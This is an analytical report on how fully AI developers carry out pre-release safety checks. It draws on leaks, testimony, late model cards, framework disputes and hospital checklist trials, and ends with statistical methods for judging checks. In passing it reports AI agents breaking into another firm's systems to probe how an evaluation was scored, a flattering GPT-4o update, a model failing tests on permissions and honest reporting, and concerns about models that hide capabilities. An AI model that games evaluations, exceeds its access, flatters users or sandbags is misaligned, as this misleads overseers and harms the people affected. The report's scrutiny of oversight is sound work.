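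According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the developer must retain an independent third party to audit its compliance. The developer will therefore choose the auditor and presumably pay for the audit. Carahsoft's *Illinois SB 315 Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a technology vendor's summary, adds that the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer and that the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days. A ban on financial interests would exclude an auditor who owns shares in the developer, but it would still allow one who hopes to be hired again the next year.

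The law also sets requirements for auditor access and record-keeping, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Their effect depends heavily on how auditors and regulators apply them. An auditor could discover that nobody did a check by comparing sign-offs with run logs, but the finished forms alone would show only the same ticks that the executive who approved the launch saw.

A compliance audit is also limited to testing whether a company followed the law and its own framework. If the framework commits the company only to "appropriate testing before release", the auditor has little to compare with the logs. A developer that wants a useful audit should put its release checklist in the framework, or at least give it to the auditor as the standard to apply.

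## How fully AI developers have carried out their own checks

The first audits under the Illinois law are more than a year away. Until then, outsiders learn about AI developers' checks mainly from leaks, court testimony, published documents and the companies' own admissions. The cases below come from AI developers, so they apply more directly than evidence from aviation or surgery. But people collected them because something went wrong or somebody complained. Nobody has counted the checks that were done properly, so AI has no figure equivalent to the 47% that researchers measured on video in Copenhagen.

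Many of the cases are also accusations. A company's admission or a public document can settle a point, but even a plausible account from an anonymous employee or an opponent's lawyer is not enough on its own.

### Checks skipped or bypassed

Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021 to review powerful models before their first release. The companies agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review, and the board reviewed GPT-4, among other models.

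In late 2022, Microsoft tested a new version of its Bing search engine on users in India. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, later told the New York Times he had heard that Microsoft did this without the board's approval. According to the story, which the NZ Herald also carried, the board found out because Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop a wider launch. *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* (Mollman, 2023) describes disturbing replies that a user in India reported on Microsoft's public forum on 23 November 2022.

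Microsoft's explanation has changed. In February 2023 it told Semafor that it had been testing a chat feature based on "earlier models" in India since late 2020. In 2024 its spokesman Frank Shaw told the New York Times that the India tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. The company later confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, which summarises a New Yorker investigation.

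That confirmation covers only the use of GPT-4. The claim that approval was missing still rests on insiders' accounts, and Kokotajlo was repeating what others had told him. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out in 2024 that this was Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the article and that Microsoft denied it. But the complaint was at least partly true, which shows the risk of trusting a denial too quickly.

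In winter 2022 Sam Altman told OpenAI's directors that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. One director, Helen Toner, later learned that it had approved only one, according to a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, summarised in *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*.

The second case came out in 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Mira Murati, the company's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. Futurism's *Under Oath* reports that she answered "no" when asked whether he had been telling the truth. The model was probably GPT-4 Turbo, because Musk's lawyer accused Altman of releasing that model without a safety review and falsely telling others it did not need one.

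The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that David Schizer, a law professor and expert witness paid by Musk's side, testified about this accusation. He said a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, which is an example of process accountability. But he was assuming that the lawyer for Musk's side could prove the facts, and OpenAI's lawyer questioned how much he knew about AI.

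The jury sided with Altman, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). The case was about whether OpenAI had abandoned its charitable mission, so the verdict does not establish whether anyone reviewed GPT-4 Turbo.

If these two accounts are right, the person who wanted to go ahead told OpenAI's directors in one case, and its chief technology officer in the other, that approval had been given. A release system that required the safety board's written decision would make it much harder to pass on a false assurance.

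### Checks squeezed into less time

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had rushed its tests of GPT-4o to meet a launch date in May. The safety team had less than a week for the tests, and OpenAI sent invitations to the launch party before they began, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI reportedly sent RSVPs for GPT-4o's launch party even before testing began*. An OpenAI spokesman admitted the launch had been stressful for the team but denied that the company had cut corners.

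OpenAI's fuller reply, in the Sun Journal, is more persuasive than the denial. A representative said that he had seen in April how tight the timing would be and had agreed with the company's leaders on a "fallback plan" to launch an earlier version of GPT-4o, which the team had already tested, if the tests found anything alarming. The team rehearsed for weeks and had human evaluators waiting in different cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars.

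A fallback makes it easier for executives to accept a bad test result, because they can keep the launch date and the launch party. Other developers could do the same. But a fallback works only if a week of testing is long enough to reveal a bad result.

OpenAI has also described much longer testing of GPT-4o. In OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, it reports that more than 100 outside testers from 29 countries had access to the model for several months before deployment. The two accounts are compatible because the outside testers used snapshots of the model from different stages of training. The hurried week came after the new version was ready, when OpenAI had only days for its own final tests.

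Most of the OpenAI red-teamers Sherwood News spoke to in 2024 found the process robust and well thought out. They were in a good position to judge their own part of the testing but may not have seen what happened in the final week.

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported, citing eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing, that staff and outside groups had recently had only days to evaluate new models, compared with months previously. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI responded that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. The same month, METR said it had tested OpenAI's o3 model in a relatively short time and with only simple tools.

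Testing time is a crude measure of how thorough a company's checks are. An automated test can do in an hour what took a team two weeks in 2023, if someone already knows what to test for. Automated tests are much less useful for finding dangers nobody has thought of, and the two months of testing GPT-4 apparently found some of these. A company that shortens its testing should therefore state whether it has cut tests for known dangers or the search for unknown ones.

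### Reports that came late or not at all

Cases of missing safety reports are the best documented because anyone can notice them. The three that drew the most criticism were all in 2025.

| Model | Released | Safety report | Developer's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 25 March 2025 | A short model card 22 days later | The March version was experimental, and Google had already tested it |
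| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 14 April 2025 | No system card | GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 9 July 2025 | A model card about six weeks later | A safety adviser said xAI had tested for dangerous capabilities |

These explanations have some merit. GPT-4.1 was less capable overall than o3, which OpenAI released with a system card the same week, and OpenAI added some GPT-4.1 test results to a public web page in May. But Google had made its "experimental" model available to the public, and people can misuse an experimental model as easily as a finished one. In August 2025, 60 British politicians accused Google of breaking a promise it had made at the Seoul AI summit. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments.

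These companies may have done every test on time and only published the results late. OpenAI published GPT-4o's system card in August 2024, three months after the launch, and the card described work done before the launch. Late publication is still a problem, because outsiders cannot point out a weak test until customers already have the model.

The same developers have since published their safety documents more promptly. OpenAI published a safety report with GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and a system card for GPT-6.2 that November. Google published a report under its Frontier Safety Framework for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, and xAI published a model card for Grok 4.1 the same month. The Google and xAI examples are both from 2025, so they do not show whether either company remained prompt in 2026.

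Since January 2026, California has required developers to publish transparency reports for frontier models, which it defines as models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers can no longer avoid this duty by calling a model experimental or using their own definition of "frontier", and a delay in publishing as long as Grok 4's could now break the law.

### Checks that departed from the written policy

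Anthropic reviewed its first year under the Responsible Scaling Policy in October 2024 and admitted several shortfalls. It finished one set of evaluations three days late. It replaced some of the placeholder tests named in the policy without making clear where it would record the change. In some tests, it left out basic ways of improving a model's performance, such as asking it to reason step by step.

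Anthropic concluded that these lapses had posed minimal risk. It had used the three-day delay to improve the tests, considered the replacement tests more accurate, and believed that its models were well below the danger thresholds anyway. The delay hardly matters, but the weak prompting is more serious because it makes a model look less capable than it is. The results that reassured Anthropic therefore came partly from tests it had acknowledged were flawed. Its models may well have been far enough below the thresholds to allow for this, but readers had to rely on the company's own judgment.

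A developer can also avoid a breach by changing the rule first. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its next level of models so that the standard no longer required protection against theft by sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under that standard. Anthropic listed the change in the policy's public version history, and a company may have good reasons to correct an unrealistic rule. But an auditor who compared the release only with the policy then in force would have found nothing wrong.

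In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it rated High for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of violating SB 53, California's AI safety law, by not following its own framework. OpenAI disputes the claim (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

Under OpenAI's framework, models with High cyber capability need special safeguards in case the model itself deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do. The Midas Project found no sign that OpenAI had these safeguards in place before it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI replied that the safeguards are needed only when high cyber risk comes "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It judged that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. OpenAI conceded that the framework's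 wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the point in the model's safety report.

OpenAI's case is weak in the first of these two disagreements. It published its clarification alongside the model that benefited from it. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and found no ambiguity. Even if they were ambiguous, OpenAI could have settled their meaning before the release, when it was less obvious which reading would be convenient. Until the company publishes its revised framework, the same dispute could arise over the next model rated High.

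The other disagreement is about whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy. OpenAI relied on indirect tests and the judgement of its experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, and admits that it has no definitive way to measure it. The Midas Project objects that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped public rankings for completing tasks on its own. That is a reason for doubt, but it does not prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had the kind of autonomy OpenAI meant.

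California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, so this remains an allegation. OpenAI maintains that it complied with the law.

### Accusations by state officials

State governments have made broader claims. In June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI and Altman, alleging that they ignored warnings from inside and outside the company and suppressed the internal ones, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. This complaint, like California's November lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack, is one side's account, written before the other side had answered in court.

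Officials can also get details wrong when they write soon after an incident. On 4 August the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and other states' attorneys general wrote to OpenAI about the same attack, in which an agent had carried out more than 17,000 actions by Hugging Face's interim count. Their letter described the intrusion as an attempt to steal an answer key and cheat on a safety evaluation. Three weeks later METR reported that the agents' actions seemed aimed mainly at understanding how the scoring worked. OpenAI had failed to contain its models under either account, but METR's deserves more weight because METR investigated the agents' behaviour, while the letter drew partly on press reports.

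### Checks that held a model back

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o even though a few expert testers had felt that something was slightly off. The update made ChatGPT flatter users and encourage bad ideas, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. In an unusually frank account, the company said it had no specific test for flattery in its release process and had released the update because automated tests and a trial with some users had good results. It said that decision was wrong.

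The testers had done their job, and the people deciding on the launch had heard their concerns, but OpenAI had not agreed beforehand how much a vague concern should count. It later promised to let such concerns block a launch even when the measurements looked good.

Three later models did wait.

In July 2025, Sam Altman postponed the release of OpenAI's open-weight models to allow more safety tests. OpenAI then trained a version of the larger model to be as harmful as possible in biology and cybersecurity. Its Safety Advisory Group concluded that even this version did not reach the High threshold, and OpenAI released the models on 5 August. No test is known to have failed. OpenAI delayed the release by a few weeks because it decided it had too little evidence.

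**GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026.** The model failed some tests on permissions and honest reporting. It is unclear what score it needed to pass, or whether OpenAI had chosen one before seeing the results. The 2025 Preparedness Framework does not include permissions or honesty among the capabilities it tracks, so the check that stopped the model may not have been one of the framework's thresholds.

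The chief executive had the authority to make or delegate the decision, but it is unclear who first proposed stopping. Knowing whether the Safety Advisory Group recommended stopping, or had to argue for it, would tell us a lot about how the process works under pressure.

Mark Zuckerberg said in September 2026 that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*. It is unclear which check the model failed, if any, or who decided to delay it. Zuckerberg was suggesting at the time that the industry did not need to slow down together, so he had a reason to present Meta as careful enough on its own. His account may be accurate, but it is weak evidence of how fully Meta carried out its checks.

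OpenAI's pause in August 2026 is better documented, although it held back training and research rather than a finished product, and came only after the company's models had broken into another firm's systems. Help Net Security reports that the stricter security requirements caused significant costs and delays, and that the extra monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing used to run the models it covered. These figures come from OpenAI itself, but a company is unlikely to take on such costs for show, so the pause is more convincing than a completed form.

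### What the scorecards measure

Several groups have tried to compare developers systematically. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues (2025) listed what a company might have done under each of the eight promises that leading companies had made to the Biden administration from 2023 onwards, then looked for public evidence of each action. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, publishes an *AI Safety Index* in which a panel of experts grades companies on public evidence and their answers to a survey. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Lily Stelling and colleagues (2025) scored the text of published frameworks against standards from other hazardous industries. The *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, produced by a fourth group, covers what companies disclose about how they build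 and distribute their models.

| Scoring | What it covers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, August 2025 | 16 companies, eight promises | Average 53%; OpenAI highest at 83% |
| *AI Safety Index*, December 2025 | Eight companies, 35 indicators | Anthropic and OpenAI C+, Google DeepMind C, the other five D or D− |
| Stelling and colleagues, December 2025 | 12 frameworks, 65 criteria | 8% to 35% |
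| *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, December 2025 | Disclosure about models and their use | Average about 40 out of 100; IBM 95, xAI and Midjourney 14 |

These figures are about a year old, and newer editions may rank the companies differently.

None of the four assessments involved watching anyone carry out a check. Wang and colleagues, like the transparency index, score what companies disclose. Stelling and colleagues score companies' frameworks, which are plans, so a company could do well even if its staff ignored its framework. They found that a company could reach 52% just by adopting the best practices already in any company's framework, and that almost none of the companies had set a numerical limit on the risk they would accept. That criticism is useful, but it concerns whether a check exists, which is the first link between a check and less harm.

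The *AI Safety Index* covers slightly more than published practices because companies can describe unpublished ones in its survey. But the companies supply the answers themselves, and a company that does not reply misses a chance to improve its grade.

The lowest average score that Wang and colleagues reported, 17% for protecting model weights from theft, is especially hard to interpret. Of the 16 companies, 11 got zero. A zero could mean that a company's security is poor, or that its security is good but it does not want to reveal the details to potential thieves.

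For about six weeks, outsiders also had no report to read on Grok 4, only an adviser's statement that xAI had tested it for dangerous capabilities. A score based on published results during that time would have been the same whether xAI had run thorough tests or none.

**Example – three companies and one question**

A scorecard that gives companies one point for publishing their red-teaming results would give no point to a company that did the red-teaming but withheld the results on its lawyers' advice. A company that did no red-teaming would get the same score.

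The three companies score one, zero and zero. These scores are fair if the purpose is to encourage openness, but a customer who used them to choose the safer model could not tell the second company from the third.

Scorers can reasonably defend giving companies no credit when they disclose nothing, because otherwise careless companies would stay silent. This puts pressure on every company to publish, which makes the scores useful for campaigning, but they are a poor estimate of how often staff complete their checks. OpenAI got the highest mark from Wang and colleagues, yet more of the known lapses involve OpenAI than any other developer.

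### How the record favours quiet companies

The lapses and disputes reached the public by different routes:

| Route | Cases |
|---|---|
| Leaks, former insiders and testimony | The Bing test in India; the GPT-4 enhancements; GPT-4 Turbo's review; testing time for GPT-4o; testing time at OpenAI in 2025 |
| Outsiders reading public documents, or noticing their absence | Late or missing reports for GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4; the safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex |
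| The company's own account | Anthropic's shortfalls in 2024; the testers' doubts about the flattering GPT-4o |

Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations would also go in the last row. Leaving those aside, eight of the 12 cases concern OpenAI. OpenAI may be less careful than its competitors, but there are other reasons to expect a high count. ChatGPT made the company famous, so reporters pay close attention to it. Several of its safety staff left unhappily and have spoken in public. Musk's lawsuit put former executives and directors under oath, which no comparable case has done at Google, Meta or xAI. OpenAI also publishes a lot, and the Midas Project could accuse it of departing from its framework only because the framework was public and specific.

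The same few stories also recur. Fortune (2025) noted that much of the "OpenAI Files", a collection released in June 2025, had already been in the press. The Bing test has appeared in a newspaper report, a magazine investigation and a book, so a reader who sees all three may mistake it for three separate lapses.

Anthropic disclosed its best-known shortfalls in its own reports, so it chose the wording and could add a reassuring explanation to each. It deserves credit for publishing them, and a company that got only criticism for its honesty would soon stop. But self-disclosure reveals only the lapses that the company has noticed and is willing to admit.

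None of these lapses involves Meta or a Chinese developer, but that does not show that their staff complete every check.

Counts of publicly known lapses cannot rank developers, because nobody knows what share of each developer's lapses becomes public. Suppose an open company has 10 lapses in a year and 60% become public, while a secretive one has 30 and 10% become public. The public then knows of six lapses at the open company and three at the secretive one, so the open company looks twice as bad even though it had a third as many lapses.

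Public reporting of successful checks is also biased. A company has every reason to announce that it delayed a model for safety, but little reason to disclose that an executive overruled a check that nearly stopped a release. Routine successes probably go unreported too, since few people would write about a bug that an engineer found and fixed within a day.

Outside review could correct some of this, but only if every developer has to accept it on similar terms. Several industry leaders seemed to be moving that way in September 2026. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a shared standards body to test models before release, that OpenAI backed a bill in Congress to require embedded evaluators, and that Musk wanted rival companies to test each other's models.

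Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testing could become a "checkbox exercise" unless companies had to fix what the testers found and somebody was clearly responsible for each part. She also wanted a way to tell the relevant outsiders when a model fails a check. If every developer had to report failures in the same form, the companies that chose to publish theirs would no longer be the only ones judged on how many they had.

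## Whether completed checks reduce harm

To learn whether safety checks reduce harm, someone has to compare how much harm follows when staff do the checks and when they don't. Reports of failed checks would not show this, even if every AI developer published them. No AI developer appears to have published such a comparison. The evidence below comes from hospitals, and the results conflict.

Three studies reported large benefits. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) tested the WHO checklist in eight hospitals in eight countries. *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues) studied its introduction in two Norwegian hospitals. *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (Pronovost, Needham and colleagues, 2006) studied an effort in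 intensive care units, mostly in Michigan, to prevent infections from catheters placed in large veins.

Four other studies had disappointing results. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) studied the adoption of surgical checklists across the province. *A Cluster Randomised Trial of a Multifaceted Quality Improvement Intervention*, led by Alexandre Cavalcanti and published in full in 2016, tested daily checklists in Brazilian intensive care. The BetterBirth trial (Katherine Semrau and colleagues, 2017) tested a childbirth checklist in India. Julian Bion and colleagues (2013) evaluated Matching Michigan, England's attempt to repeat the American success.

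| Programme | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight hospitals | 3,733 patients before, 3,955 after | Complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%, deaths from 1.5% to 0.8% |
| Norway | 2,212 operations before, 3,083 after; five surgical specialties started in random order | Complications fell from 19.9% to 12.4%; no clear change in deaths |
| Michigan | 103 intensive care units, followed for up to 18 months | Average infections per 1,000 catheter-days fell from 7.7 to 1.4 |
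| Ontario | 109,341 operations before, 106,370 after, in 101 hospitals | Complications 3.86% before and 3.82% after; deaths 0.71% and 0.65% |
| Brazil | 118 intensive care units, randomly assigned; 6,761 patients | Deaths 32.9% with the programme and 34.8% without; no difference after adjustment |
| India | 60 matched pairs of birth facilities, randomly assigned; about 158,000 births | Death or severe complications 15.1% with the programme, 15.3% without |
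| England | 215 intensive care units, which joined in stages | Infections in adult units fell from 3.7 to 1.5 per 1,000 catheter-days, but no faster after staff were trained |

### Whether harm would have fallen anyway

The eight-hospital study that made the surgical checklist famous had no control group. Haynes and colleagues compared patients' outcomes in the same operating rooms before and after introducing the checklist. They argue that such a large improvement was unlikely to happen by itself in less than a year, which seems right. However, people may work more carefully when they know they are being studied (the Hawthorne effect). The improvement appeared whether or not a data collector was in the room, but the hospitals still knew they were in a study.

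Better-timed antibiotics may explain some of the improvement. At one hospital, staff gave antibiotics at the right time in 30% of cases before the checklist and 96% afterwards, and surgical wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. Another hospital's results are harder to explain. Complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%, even though teams took six basic safety measures for 94% of patients both before and after the checklist. Better conversations may have helped, but the researchers could not measure how often teams held the new briefings, so something else may have been responsible.

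In Michigan, the checklist was part of a much larger programme. Each unit chose a doctor and a nurse to lead the work, kept the necessary supplies on one cart, and received regular reports of its infection rate. Staff stopped colleagues who skipped a step, except in emergencies. The researchers also wrote to hospital chief executives, asking them to stock chlorhexidine, an antiseptic. At the start, 19% of the hospitals included it in their catheter kits, and six weeks after the letter 64% had it on their carts.

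Pronovost and colleagues did not observe whether staff followed the steps, so they cannot separate the checklist's effect from that of the rest of the intervention. Pronovost told American Medical News (2007) that greater attention to infections might explain the result. A short burst of enthusiasm is a less likely explanation, because infection rates stayed lower for 18 months after units took part, according to AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient safety site.

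England's results show why a control group matters. Infections fell by more than half, but the decline did not speed up after staff received training, and infections that patients had caught before reaching intensive care fell too. Bion and colleagues concluded that the programme was probably part of a wider improvement in English hospitals. This does not prove that the same thing happened in Michigan, where Allison Lipitz-Snyderman and colleagues found in 2011 that deaths among older intensive care patients had fallen somewhat more than in the surrounding region.

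The Norwegian trial deals with this problem better than the other two favourable studies. In this stepped-wedge trial, Haugen and colleagues introduced the checklist to one specialty at a time, in random order, so they could compare specialties that had started with those still waiting. The benefit remained after they adjusted for changes over time and differences between patients.

The trial is still small in one important respect, because it staggered the checklist's introduction across only five specialties. All five started within a few months, and the researchers did not calculate how much operations within a specialty resembled each other, so the result is probably less certain than it looks. They also report a lower complication rate of 11.5%, which leaves out 820 operations in which teams did only part of the checklist or none of it. The reported rates imply that about 15% of those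 operations led to complications, compared with 20% before the checklist. Either doing part of the checklist helped, or something else had improved as well.

### Whether staff did the checks

Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in 92% of operations in the spring of 2010 and at least 98% after that. *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*, in The Hospitalist, raises the main doubt about these figures, which is that the hospitals were reporting on themselves and probably overstated their compliance. In other hospitals, observers have watched teams skip much of a checklist that the records showed as complete.

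Urbach and colleagues agree that poor use could explain their result, but this is only a guess because nobody watched a sample of Ontario's operations. Relying on this explanation is also dangerous, because if supporters blame every failure on poor use, no result can count against the checklist. Almost all the hospitals did more than hand out a form, since 97 of the 101 had some kind of training or special programme, although the province did not require formal team training.

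The Ontario study, like the eight-hospital study, compared patients before and after hospitals introduced the checklist. Surgery tends to get safer over time, so this design would usually make a checklist look more effective than it is, and is unlikely to explain the lack of improvement in Ontario. But Ontario's patients had less to gain from a checklist because their risk of death was already low. About 61% had outpatient procedures, compared with about 10% in the eight hospitals.

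The Ontario results are also compatible with a modest benefit. They rule out anything like a halving of deaths, but deaths could have fallen by as much as 20% or risen slightly. If the drop in the death rate from 0.71% to 0.65% was real, about 64 fewer patients died in the three months studied. Critics writing in Longwoods objected to the study's methods and worried that its publication would harm patients. One of them had helped to introduce the checklist across Canada, so he had a stake in its success.

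Wilton van Klei and colleagues (2012) seem to offer direct evidence that full completion matters. After a Dutch hospital made the checklist mandatory, teams completed all of it in only 39% of operations. Urbach and colleagues quote the following odds of death compared with patients treated before the checklist arrived:

- 0.23 times as high when teams completed the whole checklist
- 1.16 times as high when they completed part of it, which could be chance
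- 1.57 times as high when they completed none of it.

The comparison is flawed, as the last figure shows. Patients treated before the checklist was introduced also went without one, so its absence cannot explain why the later group did so much worse. The later patients were probably sicker or needed more urgent surgery. A team may skip the checklist when a patient is bleeding heavily, and the patient may then die for unrelated reasons. If a patient dies during the operation, the team may also never complete the last part of the checklist.

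**Example – a checklist that does nothing**

A hospital does 800 planned operations, in which 1% of patients die, and 200 emergency operations, in which 10% die. Its checklist has no effect on anyone. Teams complete it in 600 of the planned operations but only 20 of the emergencies.

Eight of the 620 patients with a completed checklist die (1.3%), compared with 20 of the other 380 (5.3%). Completing the checklist appears to cut the risk of death to about a quarter, although it prevents no deaths.

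To address this problem, Van Klei and colleagues adjusted for differences they could measure, such as how ill patients were. After adjustment, full completion was associated with odds of death 0.44 times as high, a much weaker link than the 0.23 above. Unrecorded differences could explain some of the remaining link, so although full completion may well save lives, this study cannot show how many.

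### When staff do the checks and harm stays the same

The BetterBirth trial's result is the hardest for supporters of checklists to dismiss, because observers confirmed that birth attendants had changed their behaviour. Coaches visited the attendants for eight months to help them use WHO's Safe Childbirth Checklist. Independent observers then watched births in 15 of the 60 pairs of facilities and counted how many of 18 essential practices, such as handwashing, the attendants carried out.

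| | Facilities with coaching | Facilities without |
|---|---|---|
| Two months after the start | 73% of practices | 42% |
| Twelve months after the start, when coaching had been over for four months | 62% | 44% |

Coaching worked, though part of its effect faded after the coaching ended. But mothers and babies were no better off. Although the trial was large, its results are consistent with a reduction in harm of up to 17% or an increase of about the same size.

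Even at their best, attendants still skipped more than a quarter of the practices, and they may have skipped more when nobody was watching. The checklist may also have included too few of the steps that decide whether a mother or baby survives. A simpler possible explanation is that an attendant who follows the list may notice that a woman is bleeding dangerously but be unable to save her without the right drugs, blood for a transfusion, or a surgeon within reach.

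The Brazilian programme had a similar result. Staff went through a checklist on their daily rounds, set goals for each patient, and reminded doctors about anything outstanding. Fierce Healthcare's *Quality improvement intervention with checklists failed to cut ICU mortality* reports improvements in six areas, including less heavy sedation and less use of catheters. But rates of bloodstream infection, pneumonia and death did not fall. The Hospitalist points to scarce resources, limited changes in care and the trial's short length, about six months. Many intensive care patients also die of illnesses that no checklist could prevent.

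No single explanation fits all of these results. Weak study design may have exaggerated the first successes, but it cannot explain the result of the Norwegian trial. Poor use of the checklist may explain the results in Ontario but not those in India. Together, the results suggest that checks can reduce harm when they cover a common, preventable cause and staff have what they need to fix it. The size of the benefit is much less certain, and these results do not justify expecting any new checklist to halve deaths.

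### What carries over to AI releases

An AI release check also depends on having people to fix the problems it finds. If a tester discovers that an agent can reach stored passwords, but no engineer has time to close the access, the company has completed its check without removing the danger. Anthropic did better when it froze changes to its training environments and repaired the faulty ones, because the people who found problems could get them fixed.

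The comparison is weaker for the choice of checks. Michigan's programme promoted five procedures that public health experts already recommended on good evidence. Few AI checks have that kind of support. Confirming that a test environment has no internet connection addresses a known cause of incidents, but nobody knows how many incidents a particular red-teaming exercise prevents.

Measuring the benefit is even harder. Surgical complications are common and usually appear within 30 days. Severe harm from an AI model is rare, may not surface for months, and may take a form nobody was looking for. One of Anthropic's test incidents happened in January 2026 and came to light only in August. Surgical teams also repeat similar operations, while each frontier model differs from the last.

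Developers could not learn whether checks reduce harm by comparing past releases that had many checks with those that had few. The comparison could be biased in either direction, and nobody would know which bias was stronger. The most dangerous models probably get the most checks, which would make checks look harmful, while rushed launches may get the fewest and go wrong for other reasons, which would make checks look useful.

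### Thirty releases without a serious incident

Suppose a developer has put 30 comparable models through its checks and none has caused a serious incident. Thirty models are too few to show that the process is very safe, though the executives may think it is.

If each release has a chance *p* of a serious incident, the chance that all 30 releases avoid one is (1 − *p*)^30. When *p* is 10%, this is about 4%. At the usual 95% confidence level, 30 releases without a serious incident therefore rule out only risks above about 10% per release.

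Statisticians have a shortcut for this, the rule of three. After *n* trials with no incident, the highest plausible rate is about 3/*n*.

| Releases with no serious incident | Highest plausible risk per release |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

The shortcut gives 30% for ten releases, slightly above the exact figure, but it works well for larger numbers. A developer that released a model every three weeks would need more than 17 years to reach 300 releases. Its models would change so much in that time that the early releases would be weak evidence about the latest one.

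The table's figures also hold only if every serious incident becomes known. If only half do, 30 releases with no known serious incident are consistent with a true risk as high as about 19%. Even a perfect record would not show that the checks were the cause. To have an 80% chance of clearly detecting that a check had cut the risk from 2% to 1%, a developer would need about 2,300 releases with the check and 2,300 without it, which is more comparable releases than any frontier developer will ever have.

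### What developers could measure instead

Developers can measure events that come between the checks and the harm and happen more often than the harm itself. The simplest measure is the number of defects the checks catch, such as a safeguard missing from the release version. A fall in this number could mean that the models have improved or that the reviewers have become careless, so developers should also count escaped defects, meaning those found after release that the checks should have caught. If the checks catch 18 serious defects in a year and six more are found after release, they have caught 75% of the known serious defects.

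Software engineers have long planted faults to estimate how many real ones a review missed, a method called error seeding. If reviewers find 16 of 20 planted faults (80%) and 12 real ones, there were probably about 15 real faults, of which they missed three. With only 20 planted faults, though, the real total could plausibly be anywhere from 13 to 21. The estimate also fails if the planted faults are easier to find than the real ones, which is often the case because people can plant only the kinds of fault they have thought of.

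Near misses are events that could have caused harm but didn't, such as when an agent tries to send private data and is blocked. Automatic logs are a better source of information on them than staff reports, which depend on how willing people are to speak up.

The most important measure may be how often a check changes a decision. Before the release meeting, the executive could write down what they expect to decide. Afterwards, someone could compare this with the actual decision and record whether the evidence led to a delay, a narrower release or a repair. A check that never changes a decision may still be useful, because teams that expect it may fix problems early.

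None of these figures measures severe harm. A developer that uses them assumes that ordinary defects and disasters share some causes. That is plausible for a missing access control but much less plausible for a model that deliberately hides its abilities during tests.

### A staggered trial across product teams

A large developer could copy the Norwegian design for its everyday updates. For example, a company might have 12 product teams that each update an AI agent every two weeks. The company wants to try a new check in which a reviewer from another team reads 50 transcripts from the release version and can hold the update.

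It divides the teams into four groups of three and randomly chooses the order in which the groups start using the new check. No team uses the check in the first eight weeks. One group then starts every eight weeks, so all 12 teams use it in the last eight weeks of the 40-week trial. The trial covers 240 updates, half of them with the new check.

The draw matters because teams that volunteer to go first are likely to be more careful than the others. In Michigan, each unit decided when to begin. Every team also keeps its existing checks, and the company leaves major model releases out of the trial. If the new check reveals a severe danger in one product, the company immediately checks all the others for it.

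A separate group that doesn't know which updates had the new check then examines every update for 30 days after release and counts serious defects. An observer sits in on a random sample of reviews, and the company plants a few faults in updates both with and without the check.

If 20% of updates are now released with a serious defect and the check would halve that share, the trial would have only about a 60% chance of clearly showing the reduction. Doubling the trial's length would raise that chance to almost 90%. Both figures are optimistic because they ignore general trends and the tendency of one team's updates to have similar faults. Reviewers may also take the new habits back to teams still waiting for the check, which would make it look less useful than it is.

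| Result | Most likely meaning | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Observers see the reviews take place, reviewers find more planted faults, and fewer defects escape | The check works for this kind of update | Keep it, and test it again in a year |
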